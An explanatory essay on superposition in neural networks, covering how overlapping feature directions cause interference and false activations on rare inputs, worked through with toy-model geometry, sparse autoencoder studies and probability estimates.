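# Interference between features in superposition and unexpected activation on rare inputs

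## What does it mean for a network to store more features than it has dimensions?

In superposition, a layer of a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog", that the network represents as a direction in the space of the layer's activity. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so when a layer stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. The presence of one feature then shows up faintly in the measurement of another, an effect called interference. Interference does little harm on common inputs, where few features are present at once, but it may do much more on unusual ones.

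### Features as directions

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the activation vector h. If a layer has m neurons, h is a point in an m-dimensional space. A reader can't tell from the numbers alone which concepts they stand for, and this is the first difficulty in interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks compute.

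The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose the network keeps track of n features. On a given input, feature number i has a value fᵢ, which is zero most of the time, and it has a fixed direction wᵢ in the activation space. According to the hypothesis, the activation vector is approximately the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ, or h = Wf for short,

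where the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. A French sentence about a dog then produces the French direction plus the dog direction, plus a little of whatever else the sentence contains. To find out whether the text is French, a later layer (or a human investigator) takes the inner product of h with a suitable direction. The number that comes out is a readout.

The first hint that networks represent features as directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis, came from old word-embedding models, which assign each word a vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that one such model solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test and under 30 percent in a larger one. They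 also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which only some are. The strong version is false, because the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version still stands, partly because it is so hard to refute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

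Lee and colleagues describe a case in which finding a feature's direction depended on describing the feature correctly. Researchers fitted linear probes, which are readout directions learned from labelled examples, to the activations of a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes for white against black stones were right 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 percent.

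*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the formula above. Linear accessibility adds that a fixed probe can recover each feature's value by an inner product. The probe need not point along the feature's own direction. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" lie in a plane and are neither parallel nor perpendicular, a cat probe perpendicular to the happy direction still recovers the value of "cat" exactly. Errors come from overlap between a feature's probe and the other features' directions, with positive overlap raising the reading and negative overlap lowering it. These overlaps can all be zero for two features in two dimensions, but not for n features in m dimensions when n is larger than m. Recovering every feature without overlap would require the n-by-n table of probe-direction inner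 products to be the identity matrix, which has rank n, but vectors in m dimensions can only produce a table of rank at most m.

### Polysemantic neurons

Many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic and proposed superposition largely to explain them. A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, although people often treat the two as the same phenomenon.

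*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features and two neurons. The French direction starts as (1, 0) and the dog direction as (0, 1), so each neuron tracks one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71) for French and (0.71, 0.71) for dogs. The first neuron now goes up by 0.71 for French text and by 0.71 for a dog, so anyone who studied that neuron alone would find it polysemantic. But the two directions are still perpendicular, so reading along (0.71, −0.71) still returns exactly the French value, and rotating back restores the original arrangement.

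A neuron can also respond to several features without a neat rotation of the features relative to the neurons. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. Random starting weights put several features on the same neuron, and training could leave them there.

Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of features rather than by neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and a single decoder can still recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. The second condition matters because a plane can contain a thousand directions without the features' values being recoverable.

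The smallest example of superposition stores two features in one number. The first feature has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is on, a negative h means that the second is on, and zero means that neither is. Suppose each feature is on independently with probability p, at value 1. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and the decoder misses both. The expected squared error is therefore 2p², compared with p for a network that used its one dimension for the first feature and always reported the second as absent. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension makes the error 50 times smaller.

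The decoder here has to be nonlinear because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The decoder applies a ReLU, which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, once to h and once to −h.

### The toy model

Will training find such arrangements without help? Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, showed that it does, at least in miniature. Nobody can list the true features of a real network, so they invented data whose features they knew. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into m hidden numbers, h = Wx, and the network must rebuild the list from those:

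x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, with more weight on features the experimenters marked as important. The matrix Wᵀ reads out each feature along its own direction. When the bias b is negative, it acts as a threshold that sets small readouts to zero.

In the simplest run, the network had two hidden dimensions and five features of differing importance to store. When every feature was present on every input, the network stored the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU did not store more features than it had dimensions at any sparsity.

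Opposite pairs come first because of the ReLU. A feature that is on produces a negative readout along the opposite direction, and the ReLU turns that into zero, so the overlap causes no error as long as the partner is off. In a pentagon, neighbours overlap positively. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, reports that neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and that when two neighbours are on together, the readout of one is 1.31 instead of 1. Once features were rare enough for the network to benefit from the pentagon, it also learned slightly negative biases, which removed small amounts of interference, and longer feature directions, which compensated for the biases' effect on real signals.

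Larger models behaved similarly. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what share of a dimension each feature received. They divided the squared length of the feature's vector by the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors onto its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape: 3/4 for tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms. As features became sparser, the average share fell from 1, with a long plateau at 1/2.

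The toy model's loss is an average, so each pattern of active features counts in proportion to how often it occurs. At S = 0.99, any particular pair of features active together carries about a hundredth of the weight of one of them active alone. An arrangement that is perfect on single features and wrong on pairs can therefore have a very low loss.

The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made certain features always appear together, the network placed them at right angles to one another. Features that never appeared together ended up in opposite directions. In one run with two groups of ten features and ten hidden dimensions, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular. Nearly all the overlap was therefore between features from different groups, where it seldom caused interference during training.

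### From the toy model to language models

Outside teams at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so the toy model's behaviour is not in doubt. It is less certain how far the results apply to real networks. Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show superposition and a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as their models did. They were much less sure about the polygons, which they warned may be partly a quirk of the set-up. Later toy models support this warning, since changing the loss or correlating the data produces large shared blocks, clusters or rings instead.

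In a language model nobody knows W, so researchers have to estimate the directions. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on activation vectors h collected from one layer. Its first half computes z = ReLU(Uh + a), a very long vector whose entries are nearly all zero. Its second half reconstructs h as Dz + c, which adds a constant vector c to a sum of a few learned directions (columns of D), each scaled by a nonzero entry of z. The SAE is trained to reconstruct h accurately with few nonzero entries in z. Each entry of z is called a latent, and people or language models label it by looking at the inputs on which it is largest.

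A latent is an estimate of a feature and may be a poor one. It can cover only part of a feature or include part of another, and a second training run can produce a different set of latents. Labels based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly may also be unreliable. Shi and colleagues report that Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

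*Representational Capacity* (2026) treats SAE results as direct evidence for superposition in large models. Researchers extracted millions of interpretable directions from a layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, and the layer has far fewer dimensions than that, so the directions must overlap. This geometry is correct, but the argument also assumes that each latent is a separate feature of the network. That assumption is weak because the researcher chooses how many latents the SAE has. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were live.

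Barez and colleagues note that such methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and they conclude that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues (2024) are also cautious in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the report on the Claude dictionary. Their evidence that superposition definitely occurs comes from the toy models.

Some evidence for superposition does not rely on SAEs. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), whose work Shi and colleagues discuss, looked for neurons that detect two-word compounds in the early layers of the Pythia language models. Single neurons fired on a compound but also on unrelated phrases, while the sum of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from other word combinations. Superposition would produce this pattern, but Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show by counting that features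 outnumber neurons. The hypothesis is plausible and widely assumed, but the exact geometry inside any large model is unknown.

### Rare inputs

An input is off-distribution if it is unlike the data used to train the network or label the feature. Three differences matter for superposition, all concerning the features the input contains.

An input may combine features that rarely or never appeared together in training. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes networks with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. With only 1,000 features and ten active at a time, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ patterns, so a training set can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A new pattern can activate features whose directions overlap because they never appeared together in training.

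A feature may also appear at an unusual strength. In the toy model, no value exceeded 1, and training set the thresholds for that range. A feature at value 3 leaks three times as much into every direction it overlaps with as it would at value 1, but the thresholds stay the same.

Decoding can also fail when more features are active at once than the arrangement can support. If three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, a ReLU decoder can recover any one of them exactly when it is active alone, whatever its strength. But when all three are equally active, their contributions cancel, and the activation vector is identical to that of an input with no active features. No decoder can distinguish the two inputs, which Shi and colleagues call a collision.

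In these examples, features mostly vanish. The same overlaps can also push a readout over its threshold when the concept is absent, and an adversary can search for inputs that cause this. Elhage and colleagues recognised that anyone who wants assurances about a network's behaviour needs an account of its features that holds off-distribution as well as on a narrow range of inputs.

Suppose an investigator studies a direction in a language model, finds that the inputs with the highest readouts are all about dogs, and labels it "dog". Later, a strange input with no dog in it gives a high readout. Other features may be interfering with the dog direction, so that the network itself computes as if a dog were there. The network's own representation may be fine, but the SAE or probe measures it wrongly. Or the feature may always have been something broader, such as "animal kept as a pet", and the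 common inputs happened to contain only dogs. These three cases look the same in a list of readouts but need different remedies. The question is how often a feature labelled from common inputs responds to something else on rare ones, and which of these is the cause.

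## How can a feature fire when its concept is absent?

A feature's readout is the sum of contributions from every active feature, and only one of them comes from the concept in its label. When a direction labelled "dog" has a high readout on a text with no dog in it, the high value comes from the other active features.

### The parts of a readout

Suppose that a later layer, or an investigator, reads feature i along a direction vᵢ. A real activation vector also contains a remainder ξ that the features do not account for, so h = Wf + ξ. The readout is then

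vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + vᵢ·ξ,

where the sum runs over all the other features j. Shi and colleagues call the three terms signal, cross-talk and residual. The middle term is the interference. Each active feature adds its value times its overlap with the readout direction.

The toy model then applies a bias and a ReLU to the readout, giving ReLU(vᵢ·h + bᵢ). If the concept is absent, fᵢ is zero and the signal disappears, but the feature still fires if the interference and the residual together exceed the threshold −bᵢ. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes the product of value and overlap as an apparent activation of an absent feature, which networks normally suppress through learned biases.

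The equation holds whether vᵢ comes from the next layer's weights, a probe or an SAE. With a probe or an SAE, any feature missing from the tool's list ends up in the residual ξ and can also affect the readout. In the toy model, vᵢ = wᵢ and there is no residual.

A negative bias subtracts the same amount from a feature's readout on every input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives an example with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where every pair has an overlap of either +1/7 or −1/7. With six features on at value 1, an absent feature's readout is at most 6/7, so a bias of −6/7 silences every absent feature. In the example, all six active features have readouts above 6/7, so they stay positive after the subtraction, and multiplying by 7/3 brings them back to near 1. With a different six, the bias might also silence an active feature, since five negative overlaps would cut its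 readout from 1 to 2/7.

The bias lowers true readouts as well as false ones, so a strong feature reads too low and a weak one may read as zero. Rescaling only partly corrects this, because a factor that restores a value of 1 still leaves weaker values too low.

### Five features in a plane

In this example, five features have directions of length 1 in two dimensions, spaced 72 degrees apart, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon and numbered 1 to 5 around the circle. Each direction has a dot product of 0.309 (the cosine of 72 degrees) with each of its two neighbours and −0.809 (the cosine of 144 degrees) with each of the other two. Every feature has a bias of −0.4. The table shows the outputs after the bias and the ReLU.

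| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at value 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 at value 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 at value 1 | 0 | 0.218 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 at value 0.618 | 0 | 0.218 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 at value 2 | 1.6 | 0.218 | 0 | 0 | 0.218 |

When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, no other feature fires. Before the bias, the readout is 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for its neighbours and −0.809 for the other two. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.6 for feature 1 and negative numbers for the rest, which the ReLU sets to zero. The only error is that feature 1 comes out as 0.6 instead of 1.

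Now switch on features 1 and 3 together. Their directions lie 144 degrees apart, on either side of direction 2. The sideways parts of the two vectors cancel, and what remains points exactly along direction 2:

w₁ + w₃ = 0.618 w₂.

When features 1 and 3 are fully on and feature 2 is off, feature 2 receives 0.309 from each of them, 0.618 in all, and fires at 0.218 after the bias. Feature 1 receives 1 from itself and −0.809 from feature 3, which leaves 0.191, below the threshold. The same happens to feature 3, so the decoder outputs a weak feature 2 and nothing else.

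A single feature can also make others fire if it is strong enough. Feature 1 at value 2 adds 2 × 0.309 = 0.618 to each neighbour, so features 2 and 5 both wrongly fire at 0.218 alongside feature 1. They start to fire once feature 1 passes 1.29, so an investigator who saw only values up to 1 would find no false activations when one feature was active at a time.

No other bias makes the pentagon work when features 1 and 3 are both on. Keeping feature 2 silent requires a threshold of at least 0.618, but letting feature 1 show requires one below 0.191. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* generalizes this conflict into a test for features that are either 0 or 1. For each feature, the test adds up its k largest positive overlaps with other features and the sizes of its k − 1 most negative ones. If every feature's total is smaller than the squared length of its direction, some bias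 correctly shows which features are on whenever at most k are. Otherwise, no bias does. The pentagon passes for one active feature, where the total is 0.309, and fails for two, where the total is 0.618 + 0.809 = 1.427.

### Collisions and cancellations

Features 1 and 3 together produce the same activation vector as feature 2 at value 0.618, so their rows in the table are identical and no decoder can tell the two inputs apart, wherever its threshold is set. A decoder that picks the explanation with the fewest active features, as methods for recovering sparse signals generally do, would choose feature 2 and be wrong whenever features 1 and 3 were the cause. This collision depends on features having graded values. If every feature were either 0 or 1, feature 2 could never have the value 0.618, and a better decoder could infer that features 1 and 3 must be on, though the ReLU decoder would still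 misfire.

The case of feature 1 at value 2 is milder. A decoder could take the feature with the strongest readout and subtract its contribution from h, which would leave nothing for features 2 and 5. Those two features could also have produced this vector by themselves, but only at value 3.24 each, so the decoder has to assume that one strong feature is more likely than two stronger ones, which seems fair. The information is still in h, and the error comes from using a fixed threshold.

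Cancellation, as in an opposite pair or a triangle of three directions at 120 degrees, can hide features that are present but does not make absent ones fire. Shi and colleagues point out that the triangle's error has no limit, because all three features at value 100 produce the same vector as an empty input. But every overlap in the triangle is −1/2, so the interference on an absent feature can only be negative, and the ReLU removes it. The same holds for any arrangement without positive overlaps, as long as features cannot take negative values. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) accordingly treats positive overlap as the harmful kind because it makes spurious activations more likely.

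A network that represents more than 2m features in m dimensions can't avoid positive overlaps, because at most 2m directions can have no positive overlap among them. A set that reaches 2m consists of m opposite pairs. A plane therefore holds at most four such directions, and a fifth must overlap positively with at least one of the others. This makes the pentagon the smallest arrangement in a plane where positive overlap is unavoidable.

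*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses the triangle to store colours, with red, green and blue as the three directions. A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue lands on the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. Limiting each colour to at most two primaries removes the collisions, but it also rules out salmon and white. The triangle likewise passes the bias test for two active features, with a total of 0.5, and fails it for three, where the total is exactly 1. In the pentagon, collisions already occur with two active features, because direction 2 lies between directions 1 and 3, which are less than 180 degrees apart, and a blend of those two can imitate it. No direction in the triangle lies between two others in this way.

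A feature can activate falsely when its small positive overlaps with other active features together clear its threshold. The other features don't have to imitate it exactly, which would be unlikely to happen by chance in a layer with thousands of dimensions.

### Errors that an average hides

Training leaves these faults in place because the loss averages over inputs. The pentagon has a lower average loss for the same kind of reason as the opposite pair, whose error is 2p² compared with p.

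Suppose each of the pentagon's five features is on independently with probability p, always at value 1, and every output is divided by 0.6 so that a lone feature has an output of exactly 1. Inputs with one active feature then cause no error. When two neighbouring features are active, both have an output of 1.515 instead of 1, for a squared error of 0.53. When two non-neighbouring features are active, both have an output of 0 and an inactive feature has an output of 0.363, for a squared error of 2.13. There are five pairs of each kind, and each pair occurs with probability of about p², so the expected error is about 13.3p². The rival code stores four features as two opposite pairs and drops the fifth, for an error of about p + 4p². At p = 0.01, the pentagon's error is 0.0013 and the rival's is 0.0104, so the pentagon's average error is about eight times smaller, even though it gets every pair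 wrong.

The false activation adds little to the total squared error. A reading of 0.363 for an absent feature adds 0.13, while missing the two true features adds 2. Raising the threshold to 0.618 would stop feature 2 from activating on the pair that triggers it, but would require a larger rescaling. The readings for neighbouring pairs would then be 1.81 instead of 1.515, and the total would rise to 16.5p². The lower threshold therefore gives a lower average squared error, even with the false activation.

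Elhage and colleagues generalize this argument by splitting the toy model's loss into terms according to the number of active features. As features become rarer, the terms for zero or one active feature dominate. Interference that compounds, or that affects an active feature, appears in the terms for two or more active features.

The argument needs some adjusting for language models, which probably never receive an input with only one active feature. Dozens of features or more are active at once, but any particular combination of them is still rare.

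Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two sparse autoencoder latents as the product of their overlap, the fraction of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their values on those inputs. Two latents can overlap heavily but have almost no effective interference if they hardly ever fire together. Costa and Tolooshams call such overlap unrealized.

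They also worked out how one training step changes a pair of overlapping latents in a simplified SAE that has no bias and uses the same unit-length directions for reading and reconstruction. If both latents are active on the training example, a small step reduces their overlap, except in the unusual case where they make identical contributions. Only examples that activate both latents push directly against the overlap. Other examples can still turn the directions, but they don't specifically push that pair apart.

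Their experiments are consistent with this explanation. They trained four kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 16,384 latents of which about 40 were active at a time. During training, overall overlap among latents rose while effective interference fell from its peak. If activity were spread evenly, two latents picked at random would fire together on about six tokens in a million (a token is a word or a piece of one). On a rare input that does activate both, the interference is their full overlap multiplied by their activation values, however rarely they fire together. These overlaps are between SAE latents, and those between the network's own features may differ. But the same reasoning applies to anything that learns by reducing an average error, because a combination missing from the data contributes nothing to the gradient.

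Biases adapt to the usual data in the same way. For SAEs that tie the encoder and decoder directions together and allow a bias, Costa and Tolooshams derived the bias that best balances each latent. It is minus the average interference the latent receives on inputs where it is active, and the learned biases came close to this value. Because each latent's bias is a fixed number, it can cancel this average but can't adjust to each input, and an unusual input may bring much more interference than the average.

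### Which features get the large overlaps

If rare combinations matter little to the loss, a network gains most by placing its largest overlaps between features that seldom occur together. The toy models do this, and they keep features that appear together at right angles. Elhage and colleagues also found that when there is no room for right angles, the network puts correlated features close together, because positive interference between two features that are usually both on does less harm than negative interference. With even less room, it merges them, storing their sum and discarding their difference.

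A rare feature also gets more interference from its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues started with the pentagon, with each feature active 5 percent of the time, and varied how often one of them was active. When that feature became more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer, and below a certain frequency the network stopped representing it and rearranged the other four as two opposite pairs.

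Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) tested a larger case in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Their data had two sets of 100 features, and each input drew on only one set, with two randomly chosen features active at values between 0 and 1. After training, the overlaps between features from different sets were more widely spread than the overlaps within a set, and some were very large and negative. An input that mixed the two sets would activate features with these overlaps together for the first time. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a lab meeting, but the result agrees with what Elhage and colleagues saw in smaller models.

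Large negative overlaps suppress features, but they tend to come with positive overlaps, which can make a feature fire when its concept is absent. Two feature directions that are both more than 135 degrees from a third must be less than 90 degrees from each other, so they overlap positively. In the pentagon, for example, directions 3 and 4 each have an overlap of −0.809 with direction 1 and an overlap of 0.309 with each other.

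In the toy models, features often divide into groups that occupy orthogonal subspaces, and features in different subspaces cannot interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues note that this makes several interferences less likely to add up on the same feature. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the toy model, each feature settles into a single subspace once the features use all the available capacity. If large networks had the same structure, a feature could be falsely activated only by the few others in its subspace. Nobody has shown that they do, and the subspaces may be as specific to the toy model as the polygons that features form inside them.

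### Interference that helps

Interference can be useful as well as harmful when features are correlated, which changes what a false activation looks like. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the random features of the toy model with words. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out common function words, and represented each chunk of text as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which words occur in it. Then they trained the same kind of autoencoder to compress these lists into a few hundred or a thousand dimensions and reconstruct them. The features are known exactly, as in the toy model, but words such as "December" and "Christmas" occur together as often as they do in real text.

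Interference can help when words are strongly correlated. Suppose the correlations are so strong that m numbers are enough to describe every list that occurs. An autoencoder without a ReLU can then rebuild the lists perfectly, and the interference on each feature equals (1 − |wᵢ|²) times the feature's own value, where |wᵢ| is the length of its direction. For example, if a word's direction has squared length 0.2, the word's own presence contributes 0.2 to its reading and the surrounding words contribute the other 0.8. If the word is absent, the contributions of the surrounding words cancel to exactly zero, so no threshold is needed.

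This cancellation depends on words occurring together as they usually do. Prieto and colleagues say in a footnote that if the correlations in a test sample deviate from those in training, the interference no longer lines up with the signal. A text that uses ordinary words in unusual proportions could then give a positive readout for a word it doesn't contain.

Real text only roughly matches the simple case, and the trained autoencoders with a ReLU used both methods at once. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its reading was 0.2 where the target was 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" raised the reading, and interference brought it closer to 1 in 81 percent of the test samples that contained "Christmas". All twelve months together nearly cancelled out along the "Christmas" direction, so a bare list of months did not activate it. In a more extreme case, the autoencoder could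 hardly recover "Beatles" or the band members' surnames when each appeared alone, but it explained more than half of their variance in context.

When the related words occurred without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the false reading down. The bias has to be strong enough to do this in the related contexts seen in training, but it also makes true readings smaller in unrelated contexts. A text with more of the related words than any training sample could presumably still overcome the bias, although Prieto and colleagues did not test this.

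The amount of help depends on how many dimensions are available. Prieto and colleagues found that related words formed clusters when they allowed 200 dimensions, and that the clusters faded as the dimensions increased to 800. The clusters returned with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is standard in training language models. A code that keeps all features apart needs directions of length about 1 for every feature, whereas a code that uses correlations can have much shorter ones, which weight decay favors. In the models with fewer dimensions, even words that the autoencoder recovered badly, with less than 30 percent of their variance explained, were in the right cluster. Their directions consisted mostly of components shared with related words. I expect a readout along such a direction to respond more to the general topic than to the word.

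### Incidental and structural interference

Ivanov and colleagues separate two reasons why features share dimensions. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" almost never occur in the same text, so a network can use the same dimensions for both and tell them apart by context. The researchers call this incidental interference, because the concepts are unrelated and share dimensions only for lack of space. The days of the week share dimensions because their arrangement in a circle represents their order, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. This is structural interference, and removing it would remove that information.

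Incidental interference makes a feature fire on something unrelated, such as a marine biology feature on a proof about groups, and anyone who reads the text can see the error. Structural interference makes a "Tuesday" feature fire a little on a text about Monday, which looks much more like a label that was too narrow. In the Beatles example, it is hard to tell interference from a narrow label. A direction whose readout rises with the band members' surnames may be a detector for one word that picks up interference, or a detector for the whole topic that someone named after one word. The answer depends on what later layers do with the direction, so the readouts alone aren't enough to decide.

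Sometimes overlap does not involve superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities. The cities' vectors still formed a map. Linear probes could read off the coordinates of cities held out of the probes' training, with 98 percent of the variance explained. Keeping only the part of each vector that encodes the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing that part and keeping the rest lowered it to 22 percent.

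This network stores two coordinates for each city, so neighbouring cities have similar vectors. An investigator who treated each city as a feature and labelled one direction "Boston" could find that it also responded to Providence and mistake this for interference. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement of directions matches how often the concepts occur together. If it does, as with the months, superposition is the likely explanation. If the arrangement appears without such correlations, the network is more likely to be storing a quantity.

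## How often should false activations be expected?

A feature absent from the input activates when its small overlaps with the active features add up to more than its threshold. A short calculation gives the frequency of these false activations if the feature directions are random. The frequency depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many the network stores.

### The estimate for random directions

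Suppose a layer has m dimensions and n features, each with a random direction of length 1. If k features are active at value 1 on some input, the readout of an absent feature is the sum of its direction's overlaps with the k active directions.

Two random directions overlap positively as often as negatively, so the average overlap is zero. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/m. The overlap therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√m, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions. The variances of independent terms add, so k active features produce interference with variance k/m and standard deviation √(k/m). A sum of many small independent terms roughly follows a normal distribution, so the chance that an absent feature fires is the area under that curve beyond the threshold. Multiplying this chance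 by the number of features, n, gives the expected number of false activations per input.

The table uses 4,096 dimensions, one million features and a threshold of 0.5, which is halfway between the average readouts of an absent feature and a feature at value 1.

| Active features (k) | Standard deviation of interference | Threshold in standard deviations | Chance that a given absent feature fires | Expected false activations per input |
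|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.078 | 6.4 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00008 (one per 13,000 inputs) |
| 50 | 0.110 | 4.5 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 3.2 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 690 |

Increasing the number of active features, k, from 25 to 50 multiplies the expected number of false activations by about 39,000, and going from 50 to 100 multiplies it by another 230. The area of a normal distribution beyond a threshold z standard deviations away shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), and z² is inversely proportional to k, so each doubling of k halves the exponent. The number of false activations grows only in proportion to the number of stored features, so storing ten times as many features would have the same effect as raising k from 50 to 64.

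A small share of crowded inputs can therefore account for nearly all the false activations. Suppose one input in 10,000 has 100 active features and the rest have 25. The average is then about 0.07 false activations per input, and 99.9 percent of them occur on the crowded inputs. A test of 1,000 inputs would have a 90 percent chance of including no crowded ones.

An investigator who studies one feature at a time sees false activations even less often. A feature labelled "dog" would fire falsely on about one in 13 billion inputs with 25 features active, and on about one in 1,500 with 100 active.

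The normal approximation introduces little error here. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution for directions whose coordinates are random normal numbers. For a fixed activation vector length, the readouts of the absent features are independent and exactly normal, with a standard deviation equal to that length divided by √m. The length varies a little between draws, which raises the expected count at k = 25 by about a tenth.

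Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved a related upper bound for random unit directions. The chance that any of the n readouts is off by more than ε, in either direction, is at most 2n·e^(−mε²/2k). The bound allows any strengths up to 1, as long as they do not depend on the directions. In the example above, it is one input in 390 at k = 25, about 16 times the rate the bell curve predicts for errors of both kinds. At k = 50 it exceeds 1 and gives no information. The bound guarantees a chance of failure below 1 percent with about 3,800 dimensions at k = 25 and 7,600 at k = 50.

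Vompa also compared the bell-curve estimate with simulations of up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each setting. The two agreed more closely as failures became rarer. The comparison excluded settings with fewer than 100 failures (0.25 percent of trials), so the estimate of one in 13,000 is supported only by the mathematics.

### Moving the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is a poor choice when a million features are absent and only 50 are present, because the absent features have far more chances to produce an extreme value. Li and colleagues derived a formula for how far above 0.5 a shared threshold should be, which gives about 0.65 for k = 50 in the example. False activations then fall from three per input to one per 500 inputs, but a present feature is missed in about one input in 29, compared with about one in 8,000 at a threshold of 0.5.

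At k = 100, even the best threshold, about 0.69, leaves roughly five false activations and two missed features per input. Li and colleagues give the number of dimensions needed to read all features correctly as roughly k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln n))², which is about 3,200 for k = 50 and 6,900 for k = 100. The formula is exact only in the limit of large k and n, but it agrees with the direct calculation that 4,096 dimensions are enough for k = 50 and too few for k = 100.

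Training can set a separate threshold for each feature, and the thresholds that minimize average error may let false activations through, as with the pentagon.

### How well the assumptions hold

Training arranges feature directions, but it can barely reduce their total squared overlap below that of random directions. Shi and colleagues review a classical result that n directions of length 1 in m dimensions have an average squared overlap between pairs of at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is only 0.4 percent below 1/m, the average for random directions.

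The total is therefore nearly fixed, so if features that often appear together overlap less than average, as in the toy models, other pairs must overlap more. Typical inputs then produce fewer false activations than estimated, and inputs with unfamiliar combinations of features produce more. Doubling every overlap increases interference as much as quadrupling the number of active features. An input with 25 active features whose overlaps with the absent features were twice the usual size would therefore cause about 690 false activations, as many as an input with 100 active features and overlaps of the usual size.

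The estimate also assumes that positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. But features active on the same input usually share a topic, so their overlaps with an absent feature may tend to have the same sign. Suppose 50 active features each overlap with an absent one by +0.01, which is less than the typical random overlap of 0.016. Together they contribute 0.5, enough to reach the threshold. This kind of interference grows in proportion to k, whereas random interference grows in proportion to √k. Li and colleagues show that someone who knows the directions can always choose active features that produce linear growth.

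Features also vary in strength. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) shows for a toy model that the variance of interference depends on the strengths through their mean square (the square of their average plus their variance), but the same rule follows from the length of the activation vector. If 100 features are active with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean square is 1/3, and the interference is the same as from 33 features at value 1. The expected number of false activations falls from 690 per input to one per 67 inputs, but half of the active features are now too weak to pass the threshold themselves.

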